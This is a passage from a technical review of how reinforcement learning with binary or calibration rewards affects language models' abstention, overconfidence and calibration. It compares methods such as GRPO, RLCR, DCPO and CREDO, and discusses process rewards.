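which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t=0.75$, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 90% sure expects 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points from answering, and one that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it does better to abstain. Ordinary scoring is the case $t=0$. According to UNU's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts*, an article from the United Nations University, the test's instructions would state the threshold and the penalty openly. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to adopt such scoring, because a separate hallucination test would do little while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

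Their argument also applies to RLVR, where the reward has the same form as the exam score. Suppose a model samples 16 rollouts for a question it can barely answer. In eight it answers "I don't know", and in the other eight it guesses, with one guess correct. GRPO gives the correct guess an advantage of +3.87 and the other 15 rollouts −0.26 each. The average advantage is +0.26 for a guess and −0.26 for an abstention, so the update makes guessing more likely. With the penalty for $t=0.75$, the averages become −0.80 for guesses and +0.80 for abstentions.

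This explains why a model answers when it should abstain, but not why it reports a particular level of confidence. A model that guesses and reports 10% confidence gets the same binary reward as one that makes the same guess and reports 100%. Training could therefore remove every "I don't know" and still leave all four kinds of confidence well calibrated. And if a model already never abstains on competition mathematics, the reward has no abstentions to remove there.

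A single threshold doesn't train a full range of confidences either. At $t=0.75$, confidences of 0.76 and 0.99 lead to the same action. Varying the threshold solves this. Suppose the examiner draws $t$ at random with density $2(1-t)$, so that low thresholds come up more often, and the model answers whenever its confidence $q$ exceeds $t$. Its average score is $2q-q^2$ if its answer is right and $-q^2$ if it is wrong. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both cases equal $y-(q-y)^2$, which is correctness minus the Brier score. Threshold penalties and calibration rewards based on the Brier score are therefore closely related.

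### Probability concentrates on a few solutions

Ma and colleagues offer a more direct explanation. They measure confidence by the probability that the model assigns to a whole reasoning trace. They state that unless the objective includes a term that encourages variety, every optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct trace. If so, the objective itself would cause overconfidence.

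The statement is too strong. The expected reward for a question is the total probability of its correct traces, regardless of how the model divides that probability among them. Ma and colleagues concede in their appendix that any distribution over correct traces scores equally well. They prove only that the single-trace solutions are the corners of the set of optimal solutions. In the table, a model starts with three correct traces for a question, and three very different endpoints all earn the full reward.

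| | Starting model | All on one trace | Even split | Starting proportions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct trace A | 0.20 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Correct trace B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Correct trace C | 0.10 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| All wrong traces | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected reward | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the objective as completely flat over this set of solutions, so something other than the reward must determine which one training reaches. The literature gives two main candidates.

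One is the way training samples its data. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that a more probable solution appears more often among the rollouts and so gets more of the reinforcement. In a group of 16, the starting model in the table produces trace A 3.2 times on average and trace B 1.6 times. Every correct rollout has the same advantage, so A gets twice the total push. For two correct solutions $y_1$ and $y_2$, a group of $K$ rollouts, a learning rate $\eta$ and an advantage $A^+$ for correct rollouts, the expected change in one update is

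$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}\right]=\eta\,A^+K\,\bigl(\pi(y_1)-\pi(y_2)\bigr).$$

The gap therefore grows, and it grows faster the wider it gets. A solution with a probability of 1% appears in only 15% of groups of 16. In the other groups, it is not reinforced and loses probability to the solutions that do appear.

The collapse can happen even when all correct outputs start out equally likely. Lochab and colleagues tested this with a small artificial model that had three correct outputs. Chance made one of them more frequent in an early batch, GRPO amplified the difference, and the model collapsed onto an arbitrary one of the three. The amplification weakens as accuracy rises, because $A^+$ shrinks when most of a group is correct.

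We should be careful about applying this to real models, because a trace runs to hundreds or thousands of tokens and almost never repeats exactly. Lochab and colleagues address this by letting $y$ stand for a cluster of solutions that share a strategy. A model could then settle on one strategy and still vary its wording, so the probability of any exact trace would stay tiny.

The other candidate is closeness to the starting model. The drift penalty in the original GRPO measures the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the starting model $a$. With such a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, the optimum is unique:

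$$\pi^*(y)\propto a(y)\,e^{v(y)/\beta},$$

where $v(y)$ is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, use the same formula for general rewards and call KL regularisation a prerequisite for optimal policies that aren't degenerate. The penalty multiplies the probability of every correct trace by the same factor, so their proportions don't change. Dymetman proves that as $\beta$ approaches 0, the optimum approaches the starting model conditioned on being correct, which is the last column of the table.

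In theory, then, a tiny penalty would prevent the collapse, but many developers leave it out. Dymetman also argues that a small $\beta$ may not help, because a network can easily memorise one correct answer but may be unable to represent all correct answers in their original proportions.

Dymetman illustrates this with strings of three symbols that count as correct if the first symbol equals the last. His model predicts each symbol from only the previous one, so it can't reliably match the last symbol to the first. At $\beta=0.1$, the optimised model puts 97% of its probability on a single string, although nine strings are correct. Gradient ascent from the starting model still collapsed when $\beta$ was small, even with a model that could represent the right distribution. He presents this as a qualitative prediction for real language models, not a guarantee.

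There is good evidence that something like this happens in real training. Lochab and colleagues and Matrenok and colleagues cite findings that RLVR raises accuracy on a single attempt but can lower pass@$k$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Matrenok and colleagues suggest this happens because raising the success rate on an easy problem from 90% to 100% earns as much reward as raising it on a hard one from 0% to 10%, and is often much easier. On the easy problem, the model only has to put more probability on solutions it already finds.

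But accuracy doesn't require this concentration. Lochab and colleagues added a penalty for distributing probability unevenly among correct solutions and tested it on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Single-attempt accuracy stayed competitive with GRPO, and pass@64 on AIME 2024 rose by up to ten percentage points.

Concentrating probability on one trace does not by itself make the model overconfident, because the model is always right at every optimum in the table. If it puts all its probability on trace A, its trace probability and accuracy are both 1, so it is perfectly calibrated. If it splits the probability evenly, each trace has a probability of 0.33, and the model is badly underconfident by this measure. The model becomes overconfident only if the concentration carries over to questions it gets wrong.

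Ma and colleagues support this step with a continuity argument. A model's outputs change smoothly with its input, so a model that is nearly certain on a training question is also nearly certain on very similar inputs, even though the correct answer can change abruptly. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish how similar the inputs must be, and a new competition problem is not a slight variation on an old one.

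Their measurements also probably don't capture this mechanism. If their average confidence of 0.88 before training were the probability of a whole 500-token response, a typical token would need a probability of 0.9997, which is implausible for a model that gets many of these problems wrong. The figure probably covers only a short part of the response, such as the final answer, whose probability can be high for reasons other than this mechanism.

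### GRPO divides by the standard deviation

Overconfidence can also come from the algorithm, even if the reward is well designed. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event that either happens or doesn't. The reward was a proper scoring rule, the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. They compared standard GRPO with a version that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. They also tested two older algorithms, RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others, and PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward.

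The synthetic data had 20 categories of question, each with its own true probability, and the "model" only learned which of 99 values to report for each. In the realistic experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity in cells. The training outcomes came from a large laboratory screen.

| Algorithm | ECE, synthetic | ECE, genes | AUROC, genes | Accuracy, genes |
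|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

On the synthetic data, the model trained with GRPO ended up predicting 0.99 for every category with a true probability above one half and 0.01 for every category below it. The true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so events in the upper half happened about 75% of the time. The gap between 0.99 and 0.75 accounts for the error of 0.24. Clipping made no difference. Bereket and Leskovec measured GRPO's error on the gene data late in training, after the validation score had started to fall, to see where the predictions would settle. Stopping earlier would probably have given a smaller error.

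A short calculation shows where the drift comes from. Suppose an event has a true probability of $p=0.7$. A rollout that predicts $q$ gets $\log q$ if the event happens and $\log(1-q)$ if it doesn't. All rollouts in a group face the same outcome. GRPO therefore divides by $\sigma_1$, the standard deviation of $\log q$ within the group, when the event happens, and by $\sigma_0$, the standard deviation of $\log(1-q)$, when it doesn't. Apart from a constant, and treating the group as large, the expected advantage of predicting $q$ is

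$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\log q+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\log(1-q).$$

Without the two standard deviations, this expression peaks at $q=p$, as it should. Now let the model's predictions cluster around some value $c$ with a small spread $s$. The slope of $\log q$ at $c$ is $1/c$, so $\sigma_1\approx s/c$, and in the same way $\sigma_0\approx s/(1-c)$. At $c=0.7$, $\sigma_0$ is more than twice $\sigma_1$. The division therefore shrinks the penalty for predicting too high more than it shrinks the reward for it, and the peak moves to

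$$q^*=\frac{pc}{pc+(1-p)(1-c)}=\frac{0.49}{0.49+0.09}\approx 0.845.$$

The update thus pulls a model that already predicts the true probability, 0.7, towards 0.845. Once its predictions cluster there, the target moves to 0.927, and then to 0.967. These targets are the values the update pulls towards, not the results of single training steps. The target odds are always the current odds multiplied by the true odds, here 7 to 3. For any true probability above one half, the target is therefore higher than the current prediction, so the drift ends only at the highest value the model can report. If the predictions start around 0.5, the first target is the correct 0.7, so the bias appears only after the model has begun to learn.

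Switching to the Brier score doesn't help. Bereket and Leskovec found a similar bias with it, and the calculation gives the same target. They suspected that this holds for strictly proper scoring rules in general. It does hold for smooth rules when the spread is small, because the calculation depends only on the ratio of the two rewards' slopes at $q$, which is always $1-q$ to $-q$.

This result doesn't by itself explain overconfidence after training on mathematics with a binary reward, though Ma and colleagues cite it among their evidence that RLVR harms calibration. In the forecasting task, all rollouts in a group share one random outcome and differ in the probability they report, whereas in mathematics each rollout has its own outcome and the reward doesn't depend on the reported probability.

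Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) prove in *GradAlign* that, with binary rewards and independent rollouts, the division changes the size of a problem's expected update but not its direction, which is still towards higher accuracy. They also give a counterexample with three reward values, where the direction changes.

The change in size may have an indirect effect. By Yang and colleagues' formula, in groups of 16, the division raises the weight of a problem the model solves 90% of the time by about half, relative to one it solves 50% of the time. More training on nearly solved problems could make probability concentrate faster, though this is an inference that neither paper tests.

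The division matters more directly when developers add a calibration reward to GRPO. If all rollouts for a mathematics problem reach the same answer, they are again all right or all wrong. Suppose this happens on many problems that look alike to the model, and the shared answer is right on 70% of them. The same calculation then applies, and the division would push verbalised confidence above 0.7. Judging by the table, leaving out the division reduces accuracy only slightly.

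### Answer tokens repeat a decision already made

The remaining explanation is that a model may already assign very high probability to its answer tokens before training. To find out why GRPO had barely reduced their classifiers' overconfidence, Yaldiz and colleagues examined the models before training. They sampled 64 responses per question and recorded the probability of the token that stated the decision. Depending on the model and dataset, that probability was above 0.99 in 95% to nearly 100% of the responses, whether the decision was right or wrong. They conclude that reinforcement learning could not have improved calibration because it had no moderately confident responses to reinforce.

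To find out why the final token's probability was so high, Yaldiz and colleagues replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning the same model had written for a different question, where it had reached the opposite decision. The model's decision followed the substituted reasoning in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability very close to 1. If the final token expressed a judgement about the question, the mismatch should have made the model less certain. Yaldiz and colleagues describe the token as an extraction step. Its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right.

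The model's uncertainty doesn't vanish, but it sits elsewhere. The probability that a model answers B to question $x$ is an average over the reasoning traces it might write:

$$P(\text{B}\mid x)=\sum_{\text{traces}}P(\text{trace}\mid x)\,P(\text{B}\mid x,\text{trace}).$$

Suppose 45 of 64 traces lead to B and 19 to C. The final answer token could have a probability of 0.999 in every trace, even though the model answers B only about 70% of the time. This uncertainty shows up in the agreement between samples but not in the answer token's probability, which is conditional on a single trace. Kim and Kang found that the same answer gets very different token scores depending on the text before it, which is consistent with this explanation.

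The argument that training had nothing to reinforce needs a small correction, because even if some responses had moderate token probabilities, a binary reward would not favour them over equally accurate responses with extreme ones. Probabilities near 1 are also hard to lower. The update changes a chosen token's logit in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. For a token at 0.999, this factor is 0.001, so even a large negative advantage for a wrong answer barely lowers the token's probability. Most of the learning takes place in the reasoning, where token probabilities are less extreme.

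This is strong evidence about why answer-token confidence stays high, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning made it high, since the base models were already overconfident. The diagnosis also applies only to the answer token's probability. A probe reads the hidden state, which may contain information about errors that this probability doesn't reflect.

Verbalised confidence might suffer from a similar problem. The model also states it after finishing a trace, and the number may simply reflect how certain that trace sounds. The results of Yoon and colleagues support this to some extent, since removing the detours from a model's reasoning made its stated confidence much less accurate. An outcome reward depends only on whether a trace ends in the right answer, not on whether it contains doubts. If training happened to favour traces that go straight to a conclusion, stated confidence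 could rise even though it was never part of the reward. An experiment could test whether the tone of a trace affects stated confidence by swapping a hesitant trace for an assertive one with the same answer and checking whether the number changes.

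## Why can a calibration reward cost accuracy, and can the two be trained separately?

RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues, rewards correctness minus the Brier score of the model's stated confidence. In their tests, it came close to the accuracy of outcome-only training. Other teams have since trained RLCR models to compare with their own methods, and they disagree about whether RLCR makes models less accurate.

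### Five teams, five gaps

RLCR lowered accuracy in some studies but not in others. Ma and colleagues measured an accuracy of 56.5% for RLCR over five mathematics sets, against 60.4% for GRPO with a binary reward. Wang, Zuo and colleagues found RLCR's accuracy to be about one point lower, and Fan and colleagues found it to be two to three points lower. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) report slightly higher accuracy with RLCR's reward than with outcome-only training.

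| Team and test | Model | Outcome reward | RLCR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 60.4% | 56.5% | −3.9 |
| Fan and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 68.2% | −2.4 |
| Fan and colleagues, programming | Qwen3-8B | 58.1% | 55.3% | −2.8 |
| Wang, Zuo and colleagues, mathematics | R1-distilled Qwen-7B | 62.1% | 61.0% | −1.1 |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, mixed | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.9% | 67.5% | +0.6 |
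| Wang, Luo and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | +1.2 |

Part of the largest gap comes from the prompt. Ma's GRPO model scored 60.4% when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence and 57.4% when it did. With the same request, RLCR was only 0.9 points behind, and it was ahead on three of the five sets. It was behind on the two AIME sets, which have 30 problems each, so the drop from 40.0% to 32.8% on AIME 2024 amounts to about two problems. RLCR may still reduce accuracy, though, because this comparison favors it: the RLCR model was trained with the request and the GRPO model wasn't. Another method that Ma's team trained with the request reached 60.8%, so a model can learn to state a confidence without losing accuracy.

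Fan's comparison is better evidence of a real loss of accuracy, because the team trained each method with three random seeds. The differences are about three times their standard errors, although three runs give only a rough estimate of those errors.

The base model and the training problems can't explain the disagreement. Three of the teams trained Qwen3-8B on problems from the same collection, DeepScaleR, and their results range from −3.9 to +1.2 points. Model size may matter. In Fan's single runs at other sizes, RLCR beat GRPO by 3.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters, matched it at 4 billion and trailed it by 3.5 at 8 billion. Ma's team found a 4.5-point loss with a 14-billion-parameter model.

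When Wang, Zuo and colleagues varied the weight of the Brier term, accuracy and ECE mostly traded off, and no weight consistently improved both. Their RLCR model also lost ten points on GPQA's science questions (47.6% to 37.6%), which are far from its mathematical training data. Wang, Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found no loss on eight general reasoning sets, so a calibration reward evidently doesn't always reduce accuracy.

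### The argument from conflicting gradients

Ma and colleagues argue that the tradeoff is inherent, because in an overconfident model the gradient for accuracy opposes the gradient for calibration. For a single question, let $A$ be the model's accuracy over all its possible responses, and $C$ the average confidence of those responses. The calibration objective is $-\ell(C,A)$, where the loss $\ell$ grows as $C$ moves away from $A$. A training step that improves accuracy makes correct responses more probable. If correct responses have higher confidence than wrong ones, the step raises $C$, which already exceeds $A$ in an overconfident model.

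In symbols, with $R$ for a response's correctness and $\varphi$ for its confidence, they derive

$$\langle\nabla J_{\mathrm{acc}},\nabla J_{\mathrm{cal}}\rangle=-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial C}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi).$$

This is negative whenever the model is overconfident and confidence correlates positively with correctness. (The inner product uses the Fisher metric, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities.)

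The derivation has a gap. A step that raises accuracy also raises $A$, the target that $C$ should match. In their appendix, Ma and colleagues define the calibration objective with this moving target but differentiate it only with respect to $C$, as if $A$ were constant. With the squared loss $(C-A)^2$ and both quantities free to move, the result is

$$\langle\nabla J_{\mathrm{acc}},\nabla J_{\mathrm{cal}}\rangle=2(C-A)\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(R)-\mathrm{Cov}(R,\varphi)\bigr].$$

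For an overconfident model, a conflict now arises only if the covariance of confidence and correctness exceeds the variance of correctness. This doesn't happen when confidence barely varies. In Ma's own GRPO run, the variance of confidence fell to about 0.001. With accuracy near 40%, the covariance could be at most 0.016, while the variance of correctness was 0.24.

The condition can never hold. Correctness is either 0 or 1, so its variance is $A(1-A)$, and the covariance is $A(1-A)$ times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference can't be greater than 1, so the covariance can't exceed the variance.

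Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, with a confidence of 0.95 when right and 0.85 when wrong. Its average confidence is 0.910, which is 0.310 above its accuracy. If training raises accuracy to 61%, average confidence rises to 0.911 and the gap shrinks to 0.301. Calibration would seem to have got worse only if we compared the new confidence with the old accuracy.

RLCR's calibration term also differs from the one in the proof because it compares each response's confidence with its own correctness, rather than average confidence with average accuracy. In the example, a right response loses 0.0025 points and a wrong one loses 0.7225, so the penalty further favors correct responses from the overconfident model. Even a true conflict between the accuracy and calibration gradients would only mean that a step directly towards one goal sets back the other at that point in training. It wouldn't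 rule out a model that is both accurate and well calibrated.

### One reward for every token

A more plausible cause is that RLCR adds the two rewards together before GRPO computes an advantage, which it then applies to every token of the response. Suppose all eight rollouts for a question are wrong, with a stated confidence of 0.9 in seven and 0.5 in the other. Their rewards are −0.81 and −0.25. After GRPO's normalisation, the rollout with 0.5 confidence has an advantage of +2.65 and the others −0.38. The update then makes every step of that wrong solution more probable, as strongly as outcome-only GRPO would reinforce the one right answer in a group of eight. With outcome rewards alone, the question would have had no effect.

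Such pushes should partly cancel over many questions, but they add noise to the training of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues did observe that gradient size fluctuated more with RLCR than with their own method.

This could also help explain why Wang, Luo and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy. For RLCR training, they kept only questions that had both right and wrong answers in the group, which removes cases like the example. That can't be the whole explanation, because they trained another calibration method, C3RL, without this filter, and it didn't lose accuracy in their tests either.

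### Separate rewards for reasoning and confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy, Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO), doesn't depend on their proof. It trains the reasoning tokens without the confidence reward. The model first writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then a number between 0 and 1. The reward for the answer is 1 or 0, as usual. The reward for the number is the negative of its absolute distance from a target. The algorithm normalises each reward within the group of eight rollouts, which gives two advantages per response. A mask applies the first advantage only to the tokens before the marker and the second only to the tokens after it.

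The target is the average of the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the accuracy of its group. If six of eight rollouts are right, the group's accuracy is 0.75, so the target is 0.875 for the right answers and 0.375 for the wrong ones. The group's accuracy is less noisy than a single outcome, and including the response's own correctness trains the model to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

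The choice of absolute distance is odd, because Ma and colleagues prove that their method yields calibrated confidence only for strictly proper scoring rules, and absolute distance isn't one. If a model is right 70% of the time on a question and can't tell which of its answers are right, the target is about 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, so the model minimizes its expected distance by reporting about 0.85. Mixing in the group's accuracy therefore reduces the bias towards reporting 1 but doesn't remove it.

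DCPO reached an overall accuracy of 60.8% with an ECE of 0.128. RLCR's ECE was almost as low, at 0.139, so DCPO's main gain over RLCR was in accuracy. When Ma and colleagues removed only the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258. This ablation is the most direct evidence that sharing one reward does harm, whatever the mechanism.

The masks separate the rewards, but both parts of the response still come from the same weights. Updates to the confidence tokens can therefore change the reasoning as well. This may be why accuracy depended on the confidence target, which by design never enters the reward for reasoning:

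| Weight of group accuracy in the target | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (own correctness only) | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| 0.25 | 59.4% | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| 0.75 | 61.1% | 0.167 |
| 1 (group accuracy only) | 60.5% | 0.209 |

Some of the variation in accuracy is probably chance, since Fan's runs with different seeds varied by about a point.

Other teams have confirmed that DCPO preserves accuracy. On mathematics, it scored 72.2% against GRPO's 70.6% in Fan's tests, and 64.7% against 64.2% in tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues. Its effect on calibration is less certain. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that it cut ECE from 0.315 to 0.122, but in Fan's mathematics tests its ECE was 0.217, no better than GRPO's 0.199. AUROC in Fan's tests improved from 0.775 to 0.848.

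### Training confidence afterwards

A stricter way to separate the two is to leave the reasoning model alone and train a separate predictor to judge its answers. Fan and colleagues added an output head to a GRPO model and trained it to predict whether each answer was correct. In mathematics, this gave an ECE of 0.106 and an AUROC of 0.902. Accuracy was 70.2%, close to GRPO's 71.7% with the same seed. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden states of their outcome-trained model and got an ECE of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.72, the same values as training with a Brier reward.

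Ma and colleagues had much less success with a network that took only the GRPO model's token probabilities as input. Its ECE was 0.271 and its AUROC was 0.575. They blame reinforcement learning for distorting the model's internal representation, but their network didn't use that representation. The other two teams' results suggest that the information survives and that token probabilities are a poor source of it.

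A second round of reinforcement learning can also train stated confidence after the reasoning has been trained. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested one such method, ReDoubt, on an outcome-trained model. Accuracy was 65.6%, slightly above the starting model's 64.2%, and ECE fell from 0.315 to 0.169. Accuracy and calibration can therefore be trained separately. The case for training them together must be that doing so gives better confidence estimates or that calibration can improve the reasoning.

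### Group-level targets

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues changed only the target for the stated confidence. Like RLCR, their method, reinforcement learning with confidence calibration (RLCC), adds the rewards for correctness, format and confidence together and applies the total to all tokens. But it compares each stated confidence with the accuracy of the whole group of answers. If six of eight answers are right, the target is 0.75 for all eight, including the two wrong ones. This makes absolute distance a reasonable penalty again, because the target now estimates the probability of a correct answer, rather than being a single outcome of 0 or 1.

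With this target, accuracy averaged 67.8% over six datasets, against 66.9% for outcome-only training and 67.5% for the Brier reward. Each figure has an uncertainty of 0.7 points, so the safe conclusion is that accuracy did not fall. ECE was 0.12, against 0.30 for outcome-only training and 0.17 for the Brier reward. RLCC is a counterexample to the idea that a shared reward must reduce accuracy.

It is harder to credit the group target for the better calibration, because its effect depended on the penalty:

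| Penalty on confidence | ECE, own correctness as target | ECE, group accuracy as target |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute distance | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Squared distance | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Logarithmic (KL) | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suspect that training with squared distance was unstable, since they stopped all runs at the same step. A group target, like agreement between samples, describes the question rather than the particular solution. That may be enough for deciding which questions to pass on to a stronger model, which is what RLCC was designed for.

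### A confidence the model doesn't have to write

The calibration rewards discussed so far all act on a number that the model samples as text. C²GSPG instead uses the model's token probabilities as the confidence and adds a term to the training objective that regularises them. It has not done especially well in comparisons. Ma and colleagues measured 57.6% accuracy and an ECE of 0.230 for C²GSPG, against 60.4% and 0.248 for GRPO, with the ECE for both based on the same kind of confidence. In tests by Wang, Zuo and colleagues, C²GSPG lost less accuracy (61.8% against 62.1%), but its ECE was 0.232, almost the same as in Ma's tests.

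Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO (for "confidence readout"), also uses probabilities, but of two new tokens that exist only for this purpose. After the answer, the model writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with it and then reaches a slot for one of the two tokens, H (high) or L (low). The confidence is the probability of H relative to both:

$$c=\frac{\pi(H)}{\pi(H)+\pi(L)}.$$

Training can correct $c$ more directly than it can a written confidence. If a model writes "0.9" after a wrong answer, the reward shows only that this response did worse than others in the group, so the model learns to write a lower number only if it happens to try one. But $c$ is a smooth function of the model's weights, so training can compute which way to move it. CREDO minimises the squared distance between $c$ and the same half-and-half target as DCPO. The readout also varies continuously, whereas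 the written confidences of Fan's GRPO, RLCR and DCPO models were less varied than ten equally common values would be.

CREDO then uses the confidence to improve the reasoning by giving more weight to responses whose outcome differs from the readout's prediction, such as confident mistakes. If a mistake has a confidence of 0.9 and the average discrepancy in its group is 0.3, CREDO multiplies its advantage by 1.15 in mathematics and by 1.3 in programming.

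Fan's main results, averaged over three seeds, are:

| Method | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, programming | ECE, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 70.6% | 0.199 | 58.1% | 0.182 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 55.3% | 0.075 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 57.6% | 0.153 |
| CREDO | 75.2% | 0.103 | 60.0% | 0.064 |

The improvement in calibration looks robust. On mathematics, ECE stayed between 0.089 and 0.123 at every positive weight Fan and colleagues tried for the calibration loss, and rose to 0.241 without it. The gain in accuracy is less robust. At the chosen weight of 0.03, the first seed's run reached 75.3%, but at 0.01 and 0.05 accuracy was only 71.5% and 70.8%, no better than GRPO's 71.7%. Without the extra weight on surprising responses, accuracy was 72.1%. The readout alone therefore seems to give about the same accuracy as GRPO.

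CREDO needs access to a model's token probabilities, and users who have that access can get part of the benefit without retraining. Fan and colleagues averaged the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the number it sampled. This raised the GRPO model's AUROC in mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 but left its ECE almost unchanged.

### Teaching the model to try low confidences

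Wang, Luo and colleagues keep the written number and deal with the lack of variety before reinforcement learning begins. They sampled answers from three open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 0.5, although many were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries. If the model reports the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, the push on that value's logit is

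$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for reporting $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward. Take a model whose true chance of being right is 0.4 but which nearly always reports 0.95. Reporting 0.4 would earn it 0.30 points more. If it does so once in a thousand times, the push towards 0.4 is about 0.0003. If it does so once in ten times, the push is 0.027, some 90 times stronger.

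Their method, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning that first spreads out the model's confidences. The base model writes 50 solutions to each training problem. Each solution gets a target halfway between the problem's success rate and the solution's correctness (0 or 1), which replaces the confidence the model stated. Most targets are exactly 0 or 1 because the model solves many problems every time or never, so the researchers drew 349 examples for each of 100 confidence values. In fine-tuning, the model learns confidence from all the solutions but reasoning only from the correct ones, so it learns to give wrong solutions lower confidence without learning to produce them.

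The fine-tuned model is not yet well calibrated everywhere. On GSM8K, a set of easy school problems, its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.306. Since it gets 94.6% of the problems right, an error that large can only be underconfidence, which is expected after training on equal numbers of high and low confidences. Reinforcement learning with RLCR then reduced the ECE to 0.028, slightly below its starting value.

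CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five calibration methods that Wang, Luo and colleagues tested it with. For RLCR, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on the general reasoning sets, while accuracy on mathematics rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. DCPO gained little in accuracy, but its AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.782 to 0.851. Its ECE fell from 0.291 to 0.088 on MinervaMath, a harder set on which it had been badly overconfident.

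The fine-tuning stage alone did not make the model more accurate (58.5%, against 59.3% for the base model), so the later gains aren't simply the result of extra training on mathematics. They do require sampling 50 solutions per problem, more than 1.8 million responses in total, before reinforcement learning starts.

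## How do process rewards help models learn to use more computation?

An outcome reward doesn't identify which steps of a solution helped, and this problem grows with the length of the trace. Checking the final answer gives at most one bit of information, whether 200 or 20,000 tokens came before it. A model can therefore learn to write more without learning which extra reasoning improves its answers.

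### Progress and what it adds up to

One way to value a step is by how much it changes the probability of success. If $V_k$ is the success probability after step $k$, the step's gain is $g_k=V_k-V_{k-1}$. Suppose a model has a 0.2 chance of solving a problem before it starts, and chances of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 after its first three steps. The gains are +0.3, −0.1 and +0.5. They sum to 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 because the intermediate values cancel.

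When the model gives its answer, the success probability becomes 1 or 0. The last gain is then +0.1 or −0.9, and the gains over the whole trace add up to the outcome minus 0.2. Every rollout for this question starts from the same 0.2, so exact progress rewards redistribute credit within a trace without changing how the outcome reward ranks the rollouts.

Redistribution is still useful because it removes noise. If each step is credited with its own gain plus all later gains, the third step's credit is the outcome minus 0.4, the success probability just before that step. The third step is then no longer credited or blamed for luck in earlier steps. The average update stays the same, but the model needs fewer samples to learn.

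In practice, the success probabilities are estimates. Their errors cancel if each step gets credit for all later gains and the last value comes from checking the answer. But some methods give each step credit only for its own gain. For example, if the estimator overrates by 0.1 any prefix that ends by restating the question, a restatement gets 0.1 too much reward and the next step gets 0.1 too little. Training then makes restatements more common. This happens because the error depends on the step just taken. An error shared by all prefixes would cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the next.

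Counting only positive gains is also risky. The example would then receive a reward of 0.8 instead of 0.7, and a model could increase its reward without limit by repeatedly making and fixing the same mistake.

### Progress measured under another model

By 2024, PRMs trained on automatic labels had a disappointing record in reinforcement learning. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, put their advantage over outcome rewards at only 1–2%. They also point out that a model's own progress can't add anything to the average update, even when the estimates are perfect, because the outcome reward already implies the same update. So they measure progress under a different model, which they call the prover. The reward for taking step $a$ after prefix $s$ is

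$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha\,\bigl[Q^{\mu}(s,a)-V^{\mu}(s)\bigr].$$

Here $Q^{\pi}$ is the chance that the model being trained succeeds after the step. The term in brackets is the change in the prover's chance of success, and $\alpha$ weights this change.

The researchers estimate the prover's chances by sampling solutions from it, letting it continue several times from each prefix, and counting the successes. They then train a verifier to predict these results. During reinforcement learning, the verifier scores every step the model writes, and the researchers add this score to the outcome reward.

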